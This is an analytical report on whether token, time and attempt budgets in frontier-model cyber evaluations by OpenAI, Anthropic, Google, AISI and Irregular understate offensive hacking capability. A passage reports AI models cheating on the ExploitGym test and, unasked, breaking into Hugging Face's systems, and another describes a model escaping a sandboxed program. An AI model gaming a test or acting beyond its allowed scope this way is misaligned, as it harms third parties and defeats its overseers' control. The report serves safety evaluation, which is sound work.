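| Attack on seven-round AES | about a week to find, 1 billion output tokens in all | $100,000 |

The HAWK project lasted ten times as long as the longest ExploitGym attempt and cost as much as almost 1,200 of AISI's range attempts at the Opus 4.6 price. A whole benchmark can still use more computation than the HAWK project. At six hours per task, the 869 tasks in ExploitGym allow more than 5,000 hours of work. Testers divide that time among hundreds of targets, whereas someone with a particular target in mind can use their whole budget on it.

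The AES project gives clearer evidence that a short limit would have led to the wrong conclusion. In the first runs, the model found nothing and declared the problem too hard, until a researcher told it that models tend to give up and need prompting. A few hours into the work on seven-round AES, it was still looking for simple attacks. It came up with the central idea about three days after the researcher's last follow-up message and took several more days to refine it. The finished attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. A tester who stopped after six hours or accepted the model's first answer would have recorded a failure.

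These two successes don't show how often such an effort succeeds, because Anthropic chose to publish its strongest attacks. Its work on several other algorithms had so far produced improvements of less than tenfold. Checking a result can also take more work than searching for it. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so anyone can see that it works, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. Cryptography also differs from breaking into a network, so the gain from a large budget may not carry over directly.

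Many attackers, however, can afford $100,000, including some of the small organisations that OpenAI has in mind in its Tier 2. None of the time or step limits in Anthropic's September card allows an attempt that expensive.

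## What reasons speak for a limited budget?

Every tester needs a budget limit because of cost. If each attempt cost $100,000, the amount Anthropic spent on the HAWK attack, trying each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks once would cost about $87 million. A low limit can also make sense because a real defender might notice repeated attempts, and because success at an unrealistically easy task may prove little, however long the attempt. These are good reasons to limit some tests, but they rarely justify a small budget when a developer wants to rule out a capability.

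### What a success costs

Attempts at ordinary benchmark tasks are fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and fifty would cost about $35,500.

Longer tasks cost much more. According to The Decoder, AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human an hour and billions for one that takes a week. AISI estimated a cost of $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so a billion tokens would cost $850. At a billion tokens per attempt, ten attempts at each of 20 hardened targets would cost $170,000, or several times that if each attempt used several billion tokens.

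Knowing what an attacker would have to pay helps in judging whether such spending is worthwhile. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one example, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. In another, the model broke into further machines on a network in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges like these as practically solved, because many attackers could afford them.

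The cost per success depends on the spending cap for each attempt. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at a task, and each attempt ends when it succeeds or reaches the cap. One would succeed after $1 of computation, 19 after $4 each, ten after $8 each and five after $40 each. The other 65 would never succeed.

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100.00 |
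| $4 | 20 | $397 | $19.85 |
| $8 | 30 | $717 | $23.90 |
| $40 | 35 | $2,957 | $84.49 |

As the spending cap on each attempt increases, the cost per success falls at first and then rises. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on difficult challenges. It occurs because a $1 cap stops almost every attempt too early, while a $40 cap lets most of the money go to attempts that will never succeed. AISI suggests using the cap with the lowest cost per success to choose a budget.

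That point is a good estimate of what an attacker would pay, but it can be a poor cap for a threshold determination. In the example, the cheapest cap gives a success rate of 20% and the most expensive gives 35%, so a model could fall below an indicative threshold of 30% only because the tester had chosen the most economical budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash's results on Cybench show a similar trade-off. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the cap from $0.80 to $2.10, the cost per successful attempt rose from about $0.34 to $0.48, while the success rate rose by about ten percentage points. (They report $1.03 and $1.45 per solved challenge because their totals include three attempts at each.)

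A task that the model never solves has no lowest point. For these tasks, Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before stopping, since a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that a task is hard than a failure after $2. After a large number *n* of failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate, discussed earlier, is about 3/*n*, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. To show that a task would cost an attacker more than $100,000 with attempts of a given length, a tester would have to spend about $300,000 on it without success.

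Few testers will do that for every task, and European law gives regulators a reason not to demand it. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that under EU law, a required test must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to longer, more realistic ones if the results are inconclusive or point to higher risk. If a model clearly fails the tasks in the cheap tests, testing could stop there.

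This is sensible as long as the small-budget test gives a capable model enough opportunity to succeed. Mougan and colleagues also say that the case for continuing until evaluators are confident carries "considerable weight" under the EU's precautionary principle. Their argument therefore supports starting with a small budget, but not relying on one to rule out a capability when a model is close to a threshold.

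Testers can also save money by distributing attempts better. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops testing a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method removed 57% to 97% of the trials in a representative evaluation with 200 items and ten planned attempts at each. It stops less readily with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. A developer could spend the savings on longer attempts at tasks whose results remain uncertain.

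Any cap based on cost also needs regular updating. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. More efficient models also lower costs. In tests reported in OpenAI's Astra card, Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* adds that the largest useful token budget grows over time. A tester who keeps last year's token limit may therefore be testing for an attacker with much less money than before.

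The assumed attacker matters as much as the price of tokens. OpenAI's threat scenarios for Astra include an intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences, and OpenAI considers well-resourced attackers as well as smaller operations. When the stakes are that large, even a cost of millions of dollars per success might not deter an attacker. A low cost cap is therefore easier to defend for the High threshold than for Critical.

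### Attempts that a defender might notice

OpenAI scores CVE-Bench by the average success rate of a single attempt, partly because defenders have systems that look for repeated attempts to find and exploit flaws, and partly because it wants to know how cheaply a model can find a flaw. The scoring suits this test because the model has no source code and has to probe a running web application from outside. OpenAI's experts also consider the flaws fairly straightforward, so a model that often misses them would probably generate a lot of activity that defenders could detect in a real attack.

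Evading detection seems to be a persistent weakness. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 56% of its attempts at evasion tasks and Astra in 52%, although Astra scored 100% on network attacks and on exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2-Codex had done almost as well in December 2025.

But pass@1 is the right measure only if the first failure ends the attack. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and after each failure there is some chance that the defender notices and blocks any further attempts. If *p* is the chance of success and *d* the chance of being blocked after a failure, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

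p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Chance of being blocked after each failure | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

Even if a defender catches one failed attempt in five, the attacker's chance of success is still about four times pass@1. An attacker with no particular target can also move on to another company after being blocked. Irregular distinguishes this kind of attacker, for whom cost is the main barrier, from one who targets a specific sensitive system and may get only a few attempts. Pass@1 is more informative about the second kind.

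In much vulnerability research, the defender cannot see the attempts. An attacker can download a browser or an operating system, run it on a private computer and reset it after every failure without setting off an alarm. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, reports that the search that found the 27-year-old flaw took 1,000 attempts and cost less than $20,000. If only one of those attempts found the flaw, a tester who made ten attempts would have had about a 1% chance of finding it.

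Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* draws a similar distinction between environments where an agent's earlier actions persist and those where they don't. It recommends assessing the two separately because the risk differed so much between them. A developer could follow this advice by allowing many attempts to build an exploit on a copied system but only a few to use it on a simulated live network. The second limit should apply to actions the defender could see, such as login attempts, not to the tokens a model uses to think or work on its own machine.

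OpenAI retired CVE-Bench with Astra because the benchmark had become too easy. The replacement tests mostly cover finding flaws, writing exploits and reverse engineering, which an attacker can usually practise unseen. The detection argument therefore gives little reason to allow only a few attempts on those tests.

### Networks without defenders

A larger budget may also raise a score without showing the capability that defines a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, but many simulated networks have no one monitoring them. An agent that needs 100 million tokens to get through an undefended network might be stopped within an hour in a defended one. AISI warned that the networks on which it tested GPT-5.6 Sol were materially simpler and smaller than real company networks. AISI also says, in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding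 past earlier projections*, that its evidence does not show how models will perform against defended company systems. The UK government cautions that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared how an AI attacker performed on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender that could strengthen machines, watch for intrusions and respond. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the best defensive strategy reduced the share of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one.

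The effect depended heavily on the defender. In a company network scenario, a defender using a frontier model reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster but locked itself out and failed to replace compromised credentials. The attacker then took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as without any defender. Some of these AI defenders also had full control of every machine they protected, and few human security teams could use that control as quickly.

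These results strongly support adding defenders to the tests, but not shortening the attempts. In the company scenario, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. An attacker that has to work around a defender, or wait for suspicion to pass, needs more time and tokens than one on an undefended network. A short limit would therefore make a realistic test more misleading by stopping the slow attacks that are most likely to work.

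A small budget makes a model look weaker and an easy environment makes it look stronger, but testers cannot assume that the two errors cancel out, because nobody knows whether they are the same size. The realism argument is also weaker when the task is to find software flaws. An attacker searching a downloaded browser for flaws faces no active defender, so a laboratory test without one can closely match real conditions if the browser has all its usual protections.

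### When more search would not help

OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on VulnLMP to poor judgement about exploits, "not breadth of search". If that is right, OpenAI had little reason to run more search. Irregular's tests support OpenAI's explanation, since Sol still had trouble coordinating attacks and turning its findings into working operations.

Poor judgement and a small budget can produce the same failures. Suppose a model has found 40 possible flaws, only one of which can lead to a full exploit, and an agent needs ten hours to investigate each. An agent with perfect judgement finishes in ten hours. An agent that chooses at random needs about 205 hours on average, but 40 such agents working in parallel could investigate every flaw in ten hours, so a larger budget fully makes up for poor judgement here. A larger budget doesn't help if the model can't build the exploit even when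 it starts from the right flaw.

OpenAI reported that Sol had trouble both choosing the right flaws and exploiting them. To see which problem mattered more, testers could have an expert choose the right flaw and give it to the model. If the model then completed the exploit, its main problem was choosing, and a larger budget might have been enough. If it still failed in several long attempts, a wider search would probably not have helped. OpenAI ran a similar test on its first cyber range in April 2025, when it gave models part of the solution code, but it does not report one for Sol on VulnLMP.

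Testers could also repeat a few of the failed campaigns with several times the budget. A lack of further progress would support OpenAI's explanation, while steady progress like that in AISI's scaling curves would count against it. Reading the records of short attempts is less reliable. For example, little in Mythos Preview's first hours of work on seven-round AES suggested the idea it found days later.

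### Treating an uncertain model as dangerous

When unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can avoid much of this work by treating it as if it has. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex at the High threshold and with Astra at the Critical threshold, and it began tightening security around Astra before it had finished testing the model. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer does not need to know how many hardened systems the model can break into.

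This works best when the safeguards are ready and the developer can accept the disruption they cause. OpenAI had been planning since December 2025 as though each new model might reach High, so it had two months to prepare before GPT-5.3-Codex. Preparing for Astra was more disruptive. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and warned users that the new safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, especially during long agent runs.

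Such safeguards have already affected legitimate testers. Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 attempts at Cybench's hacking exercises, and Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117. Refusals were much rarer in purely defensive work. When the models investigated a past break-in, Sol refused in none of its 93 attempts and Fable 5 refused in five of its attempts.

Precaution also settles only one threshold at a time. Treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High left open whether the model was Critical. OpenAI could have taken the same approach there by applying Critical safeguards during development. Instead, it concluded from Sol's failures on VulnLMP that the model was below Critical, and the size of the budget still mattered for that conclusion.

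## Has a model been judged below a threshold that a larger budget would cross?

No published test shows that a model its developer judged to be below a cyber threshold would have crossed it with a larger attempt budget. This remains possible for several models, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of any of these determinations in which only the budget changed. The most likely case is GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI judged to be below High in December 2025. About three more successes in roughly a hundred attempts might have changed that finding.

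### What would prove a case

Proof would require a formal finding that a model was below a threshold and a second test in which the same model, with a larger budget and nothing else changed, met the threshold.

This question covers only models that a developer has formally found to be below a cyber threshold. That excludes Anthropic's models, because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found to be Critical.

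Repeat tests rarely change only the budget. Developers update models between tests, and AISI found that an update alone can change the result. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated industrial network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Scores also change when a tester uses a different harness or selection of tasks. Irregular's average for GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks was 79% in December and 68% when it repeated the tests for OpenAI's February system card. OpenAI mentions no cut in the budget, so a ten-point difference between two tests is weak evidence that the budget affected the score.

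Cost records can help separate the effect of a larger budget from that of a newer model. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) compared three OpenAI models on 104 penetration-testing challenges, using the same harness but different spending caps. GPT-5 solved 67.3% with a cap of $0.75 per challenge, and GPT-5.5 solved 92.3% with a cap of $5. GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges (85.6%) for $0.75 or less each. The larger cap therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 25-point gap, and the newer model for about 18.

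OpenAI has not published its cyber cut-offs, so it is also hard to say what result would meet the threshold. For High, the best substitute is the scores GPT-5.3-Codex got when it passed all three of OpenAI's tests: 90% on CVE-Bench, 12 of 15 scenarios on the cyber range, and a capture-the-flag score level with GPT-5.2-Codex's. If an earlier model reached those scores with a larger budget, OpenAI could hardly have ruled out High for it. For Critical, the result would have to include working attacks on hardened systems.

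When OpenAI retested ChatGPT agent in August 2025, almost the only change was the number of attempts, which rose from 16 to 30. The increase probably turned one cyber range scenario from a fail into a pass, but that scenario was easy, and passing it was not enough to change the finding.

The verdicts below use four grades. A case is shown if it meets all three conditions. It is plausible if the model was close to the threshold or matched a model above the threshold, and unlikely if the model was far below. It is unknown if the evidence is missing or conflicts.

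### GPT-5.2-Codex missed by very little

OpenAI said it placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench. The model scored 87%, or about three fewer successes in 102 attempts than GPT-5.3-Codex.

The model could have closed that gap by chance alone. If each attempt had an independent 87% chance of success, repeating the test with the same budget would produce at least three more successes about one time in five. The true probability is likely lower than one in five, because some tasks are much harder than others and the model would tend to fail the same ones again.

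A longer attempt could also have closed the gap. OpenAI attributed the model's large lead over pre-November models on CVE-Bench to its ability to keep working across several context windows. It described the work as running many commands and trying different tools in an almost brute-force way. More room for this search should help, unless the failed attempts ended for a reason other than running out of room, such as the model giving up or submitting a wrong answer. Only about 13 attempts failed, so OpenAI could settle much of the question by reporting how each one ended.

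The capture-the-flag test was probably not an obstacle, since GPT-5.3-Codex passed it at the same level, but the cyber range may have been. With more attempts, GPT-5.2-Codex might have solved the two scenarios that it failed but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed. However, it also failed all four scenarios that OpenAI added in February, and at least one of those needed a reverse-engineering skill that it might have lacked even with more tokens.

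Irregular's tests do not suggest that GPT-5.2-Codex would have done much better with a larger turn limit. The firm's December tests allowed as many turns as its joint study with AISI, and the model still completed none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular added that testers might need other scaffolds and elicitation methods to find the model's upper limit on such scenarios. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though that model also completed none of the scenarios.

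A larger budget could therefore plausibly have changed the finding for GPT-5.2-Codex to a precautionary High, the same status OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex. That would not have proved that the model could automate serious attacks. A mistaken finding would have had modest practical consequences, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with High safeguards seven weeks after publishing its finding on GPT-5.2-Codex.

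### The models around GPT-5.2-Codex

The general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking deserves at least as much attention, because OpenAI did not treat it as High even though it matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's February tests. OpenAI published less about it, however.

Irregular still rated GPT-5.2 well in July, when its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compared the model with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that completed no CyScenarioBench scenarios. Irregular placed the two models in a similar range overall but found GPT-5.2 stronger at end-to-end attacks.

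These results don't prove that OpenAI used too small a budget, because Irregular's tasks differ from the ones OpenAI used for its determination, and GPT-5.2 Thinking also failed several of OpenAI's range scenarios. Still, a fuller test could plausibly have put GPT-5.2 Thinking in the same position as GPT-5.3-Codex, with no result that could rule out High.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is harder to judge. It missed the thresholds on both the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, so a larger budget would have had to raise both scores. OpenAI had already let it use up to ten context windows, which may have been enough to measure its ability.

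Nobody has published a test of Codex-Max with a larger budget, so whether it would then reach the High threshold is unknown. OpenAI ran it on new range scenarios for later system cards, but always with 16 attempts each. According to VentureBeat, the security researcher Andrew MacPherson was using Codex-Max to study vulnerability research when it turned up unexpected behaviour in React, a widely used web framework, which led to the report of a flaw that exposed source code. This shows that the model could at least help an expert, but not that it could provide the automation High requires, because a person was involved.

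Signs of the change appeared before AISI and Irregular published their joint study in March 2026. In December 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported a significant rise in success on difficult private tasks that models had almost never solved before. AISI reports that success on Irregular's hardest tier had reached roughly 60% by the time of the joint study. Neither organisation names the models behind these figures, and Irregular credits better scaffolds as well as better models. The timing is consistent with Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, but equally with other models released that autumn.

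GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest relative of GPT-5.2-Codex with a published budget experiment. Lyptus Research measured its time horizon at two token limits. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, describes the larger test as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed, so the model got a second attempt as well as a longer one. Some of the gain would have appeared even at 2 million tokens. The study therefore can't be used to predict how much GPT-5.2-Codex would have gained from a longer attempt alone.

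A larger attempt budget is unlikely to have pushed o3 or GPT-5 over the threshold. Both were far from passing OpenAI's tests, and models of that age gained less from large budgets than newer models do.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's two FrontierCyber scores

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, or about 10%. In September, it solved 34 of 226, or 15%. If a larger budget caused the increase, that would be a reason to doubt that OpenAI tested Sol hard enough before placing it below Critical.

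In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each challenge gives an agent a real system, such as a phone, a database or a router, and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Most challenges use current software with no planted flaw and no route to the goal worked out in advance. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden value. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is, so Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands by estimated difficulty.

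| Difficulty | GPT-5.5, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

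Sol improved most on the hard challenges. A larger budget could produce this pattern, because a short limit affects longer tasks first. But Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones in September, which suggests that the difficulty estimates are rough or that the challenges in each band had changed.

Irregular changed the set of challenges that it ran. The September set had 29 more challenges than the original 197, but the number of elite challenges fell from nine to seven. The added challenges alone can't easily explain the higher score. If Sol's results on the original 197 had stayed the same, it would have had to solve 15 of the 29 new ones. Irregular may also have replaced or revised many of the original challenges. Some of the variation comes from which phones and other devices are available on the day.

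Irregular warns against comparing runs made at different times, even on the same version of the benchmark, because a challenge can become easier or harder as vendors patch flaws and other flaws become public. Chance may also have contributed to the gap. If the two tests had used unrelated sets of challenges, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Sol's scores on Irregular's other tests stayed level or fell slightly. A better version of the model, or a larger budget across all the tests, should have raised those scores as well.

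| Irregular's other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 28% | 27% |
| Network attacks | 98% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 91% | 85% |
| Evading detection | 56% | 51% |

The FrontierCyber score therefore probably rose for a reason specific to FrontierCyber. The most likely cause is the changed set of challenges. Irregular could also have raised the budget or improved the harness for that benchmark alone. In July, it reported results from whichever harness worked best, and for Sol that was its own. It did not name the harness it used in September.

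The change in internet access makes the better September results harder to explain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a July challenge in which Sol had to escape from a sandboxed program. Sol looked through the program's public code repository and noticed a fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out the flaw from the fix and escaped about four hours into the test. In September, Irregular tested without public internet access, which should have made such challenges harder, so something else must have more than made up for the lost access.

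The same example is the only public evidence of how long the July attempts lasted. Irregular sets a time or token budget for each challenge but has not published any of these budgets. At least one July attempt lasted about four hours, so the limit on that challenge was at least that long. Under a two-hour limit, like the first one in ExploitGym, that attempt would have counted as a failure.

Even the higher score alone would not have met OpenAI's Critical threshold, though some of Sol's successes raise questions about where that threshold lies. On current phones from a major vendor, with the latest security updates, Sol found a way for a malicious app to read and change other apps' files. In a widely used database, it found a way for someone with a read-only account to run commands on the server. Irregular concluded in July that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets, although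 many people would call a fully updated phone hardened. OpenAI's own test required full exploit chains, which Sol never produced. Irregular also noted that GPT-5.5, an older model, had found the most severe of these flaws too. If these flaws counted towards Critical, OpenAI would have had to reconsider GPT-5.5 as well.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Stronger evidence about Sol came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The models were trying to cheat on the test, ExploitGym. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all with reduced refusals.

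Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two companies' systems. It argues that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone. Sol had already taken over AISI's simulated company network and found new flaws in real products for Irregular. The article does not address whether the attack met OpenAI's Critical threshold.

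The attack looks much like the second definition of Critical, a novel attack from a high-level goal. Nobody had even asked the models to attack Hugging Face. The budget may also have been much larger than in a normal capability test. If OpenAI ran most of ExploitGym's tasks, the models had hundreds of chances to find a way out, and a rare success would be much more likely to appear in that many attempts than in a handful of VulnLMP campaigns.

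But the unreleased model may have done the hardest parts. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would show whether Sol could have completed the attack alone, or whether Hugging Face's defences count as hardened. In a later simulation, Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, but those attempts are little evidence of whether it could succeed. On 7 August, after the break-in, OpenAI still listed Sol as a model it had assessed as High and not Critical.

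OpenAI's multi-day VulnLMP campaigns and Sol's weak result on Sandbox Bench are evidence that a larger budget would not take Sol over the threshold it was judged to be below, but the break-in is evidence that it would. The question remains open because there is no published budget for VulnLMP and no account of Sol's role in the break-in.

The same goes for GPT-6 Sol, which performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and had no long expert-led trial. GPT-6 Luna was much weaker, so it would be unlikely to reach Critical with any realistic increase in budget.

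### Why Irregular and OpenAI saw different results for Astra

OpenAI found that Astra reached the Critical threshold, so it can't be an example of a model judged below a threshold that a larger budget would cross. It does show that two capable testers can get different results with the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's experts saw Astra break both a browser and an operating system.

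| | OpenAI's expert-led trials | Irregular's FrontierCyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | a browser and an operating-system kernel | 226 challenges on real software and devices |
| Browser protections | the official stable release, including its sandbox | sandbox switched off in the reported success |
| Internet access | yes | no |
| Agents | up to 64 subagents | not published |
| Time | 12 hours for the operating system, 41 for the browser | not published |
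| Fully hardened targets | both broken | none broken |

The browser results conflict less than they seem to, because Irregular's test didn't require a sandbox escape. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code inside the browser process, but the sandbox was off. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's trial, Astra built the whole exploit chain. OpenAI says that opening an HTML file in the browser was enough to run commands on the host computer.

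Irregular's test therefore does not show that Astra tried the same attack and failed for lack of time. Astra may have failed at other browser challenges that left the sandbox on, but Irregular has not published results for individual targets. Astra's failures on the hardened targets could be due to any of the shorter time limit, fewer agents, lack of internet access or tougher systems.

If Irregular's hardened targets had been the only evidence, OpenAI might have concluded that Astra was below Critical. Astra took 29 hours to reach its first browser exploit, so too small a budget could plausibly explain its failures on the hardened targets, but nobody can confirm this without knowing the limits Irregular set. A direct test would give Astra one of the targets it failed to break, first with Irregular's settings and then with 48 hours and 64 subagents.

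### The Gemini models

Google's findings are harder to test this way because its Critical Capability Level (CCL) depends on harm, so no benchmark score would show that a model had crossed it. If a longer step limit let Gemini 3 Pro complete three of the 13 full attack challenges instead of none, Google would lose its main published evidence that the model is below the CCL, but an outsider still could not tell whether the model was above it.

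We don't know whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the threshold with a larger budget. It had many of the individual skills that a complete attack needs, and Google has not published its limits for the 13 full attacks. The model was also released in November 2025, when AISI and Irregular began to see large gains from bigger budgets.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a little closer to the threshold. In its report on GLM-5.2, Irregular put Gemini 3.1 Pro in roughly the same overall range as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found all three better than GLM-5.2 at complete multi-stage attacks. That shows some ability to link steps, which Gemini 3 Pro did not show in Google's test. But Irregular's scenarios differ from Google's, and OpenAI had not treated GPT-5.2 as High, so it is also unknown whether a larger budget would take Gemini 3.1 Pro over the threshold.

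A larger budget would probably not have taken Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think across a threshold. More steps per attempt would probably have raised their scores, but Deep Think repeatedly failed even some college-level challenges, and older models tended to make less use of extra tokens.

### What outside evaluators have said

AISI and Irregular make the most direct criticism, writing in a joint study that tests with ordinary limits may "substantially understate" how close models are to dangerous thresholds. They ask testers to publish limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. They do not name any determination they consider wrong.

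Irregular has been more cautious about individual models. In its evaluation of GPT-5.3-Codex, it described High as a conservative status that warning thresholds can trigger, and noted that the model had completed no CyScenarioBench scenarios. This suggests that OpenAI may have classified the model too high, which is almost the opposite of a complaint about under-elicitation. Irregular also works with OpenAI on these tests, which gives it unusual access to models before release but makes it less independent than an evaluator with no such relationship.

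According to OpenAI's summary, the Safety Advisory Group also mentioned elicitation in outside tests when it advised on Codex-Max, but not as a reason to doubt the finding on that model.

Researchers without special access can't easily repeat the tests on released models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused so often that it succeeded in only 9.4% of the Cybench attempts that Kassianik and colleagues ran, although it solved all 11 that it did not refuse. A larger budget would do little to raise that score, so a fair retest of Sol needs either the developer's help or a version of the model that refuses less often.

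### What developers would have to publish

Most of the missing facts are settings and counts that the developers already have. Publishing them would not require releasing exploits or naming vulnerable products.

| Model and finding | Verdict | Facts that would help settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, below High | plausible | the CVE-Bench threshold, how the failed attempts ended, and scores with a larger token limit |
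| GPT-5.2 Thinking, not treated as High | plausible | full scores and limits on OpenAI's three tests, including the four range scenarios it did not fully test |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High | unknown | both missed thresholds, and scores with one, ten and more context windows |
| o3 and GPT-5, below High | unlikely | step and token limits, and scores with longer attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical | unknown | number, length and token use of the VulnLMP campaigns, when progress stopped, and Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack |
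| GPT-6 Sol, below Critical | unknown | results of a long trial on the targets that Astra broke |
| GPT-6 Luna, below Critical | unlikely | scores at larger token limits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, below the CCL | unlikely | scores with more than 40 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro, below the CCL | unknown | attempts and steps on the 13 full attacks, stages reached, and the harm estimates |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, below the CCL | unknown | the same facts for its own tests |

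For FrontierCyber, Irregular would need to publish the budget and harness used for each of Sol's two scores, and the results on challenges that appeared in both tests. If Sol solved many more of those challenges in September, something other than the new challenges must have helped it. Irregular could then run the same version of Sol under the July and September limits on the same day.

The GPT-5.2-Codex case would be the cheapest to settle. AISI paid an average of about $10 for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so repeating all 102 CVE-Bench attempts at that price would cost roughly $1,000. OpenAI would need to repeat the test at both the original budget and the larger one, since a second run could gain three successes by luck. It would also have to publish the threshold so that readers could tell whether a score of, say, 89% would have changed the finding.
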